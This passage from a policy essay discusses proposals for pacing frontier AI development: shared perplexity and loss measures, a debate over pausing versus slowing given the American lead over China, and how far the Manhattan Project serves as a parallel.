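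They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four words. Better models have lower scores. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call *loss*. Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures the week before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that the figures would help competitors and his view that the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

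Four days after the proposal, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He also explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss describes a model just after pretraining, but much of a model's ability to solve problems comes from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A company could stay within the limit and put more effort into the second stage. Kaplan thinks the measure would be easy to game and would push companies to do this.

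The race models predict that companies would ask for a joint limit. DuPont wanted a rule on CFCs for much the same reason, and a company gives up nothing by asking. The models less easily explain why two fierce rivals shared information about their progress. This sharing looks like the kind of openness that Fudenberg and Koh's model supports, but if so, it is a very early step. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal would be much more believable if OpenAI named a limit that its own next model might reach.

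### How much time a lead can buy

In September, Dario Amodei urged a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because work on safety needed time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, he set out principles for a law. But he still rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

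Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this won't buy enough time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause at once and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

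Arithmetic supports him. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, the extra time it gains equals its lead, however much it slows. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and slow to half speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 16 months, in which the Americans make progress that would have taken eight months at full speed, so they gain eight months for safety work. If they slow to a quarter of full speed, China catches up after about 11 months, and they again gain eight months.

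If Chinese companies depend on copying American advances, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. Nobody knows how large that effect would be, but it would mean that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than Amodei's critics or his more hawkish opponents assume. Better protection against theft would also help by leaving Chinese companies less to copy.

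### How far the bomb is a guide

As in the 1940s, scientists are afraid of what they are making, and many carry on because they fear someone worse will make it first. An OpenAI researcher who signed the July petition compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks. Secrecy again makes it hard for outsiders to judge how far ahead anyone is.

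But the bomb could not act on its own, so the country that won the nuclear race had to fear other countries' bombs rather than its own. A country that wins the AI race may have to fear its own AI. The closest parallel is the worry, before the first atomic test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. The physicists calculated that the risk was lower and went ahead. AI researchers have no comparable calculation, and Evan Hubinger's estimate of at least 10 per cent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

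Verifying an agreement on AI would also differ from verifying one on nuclear weapons. Making a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, and a test leaves traces that other countries can detect. Training advanced AI requires huge numbers of chips, which are also hard to hide, but the finished model is a file that a thief can copy. An agreement might therefore work while only a few enormous sites can train the best models, but it could become much harder to enforce if methods that need fewer chips let small sites train them too.

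The Manhattan Project also had one customer and one general in charge, so Roosevelt could have ended it with an order. AI companies have shareholders and more than a billion users. According to Axios, roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI. A president who wanted to stop AI development would have to persuade or compel several companies at once, and explain the fall in share prices to people whose pensions depended on them.
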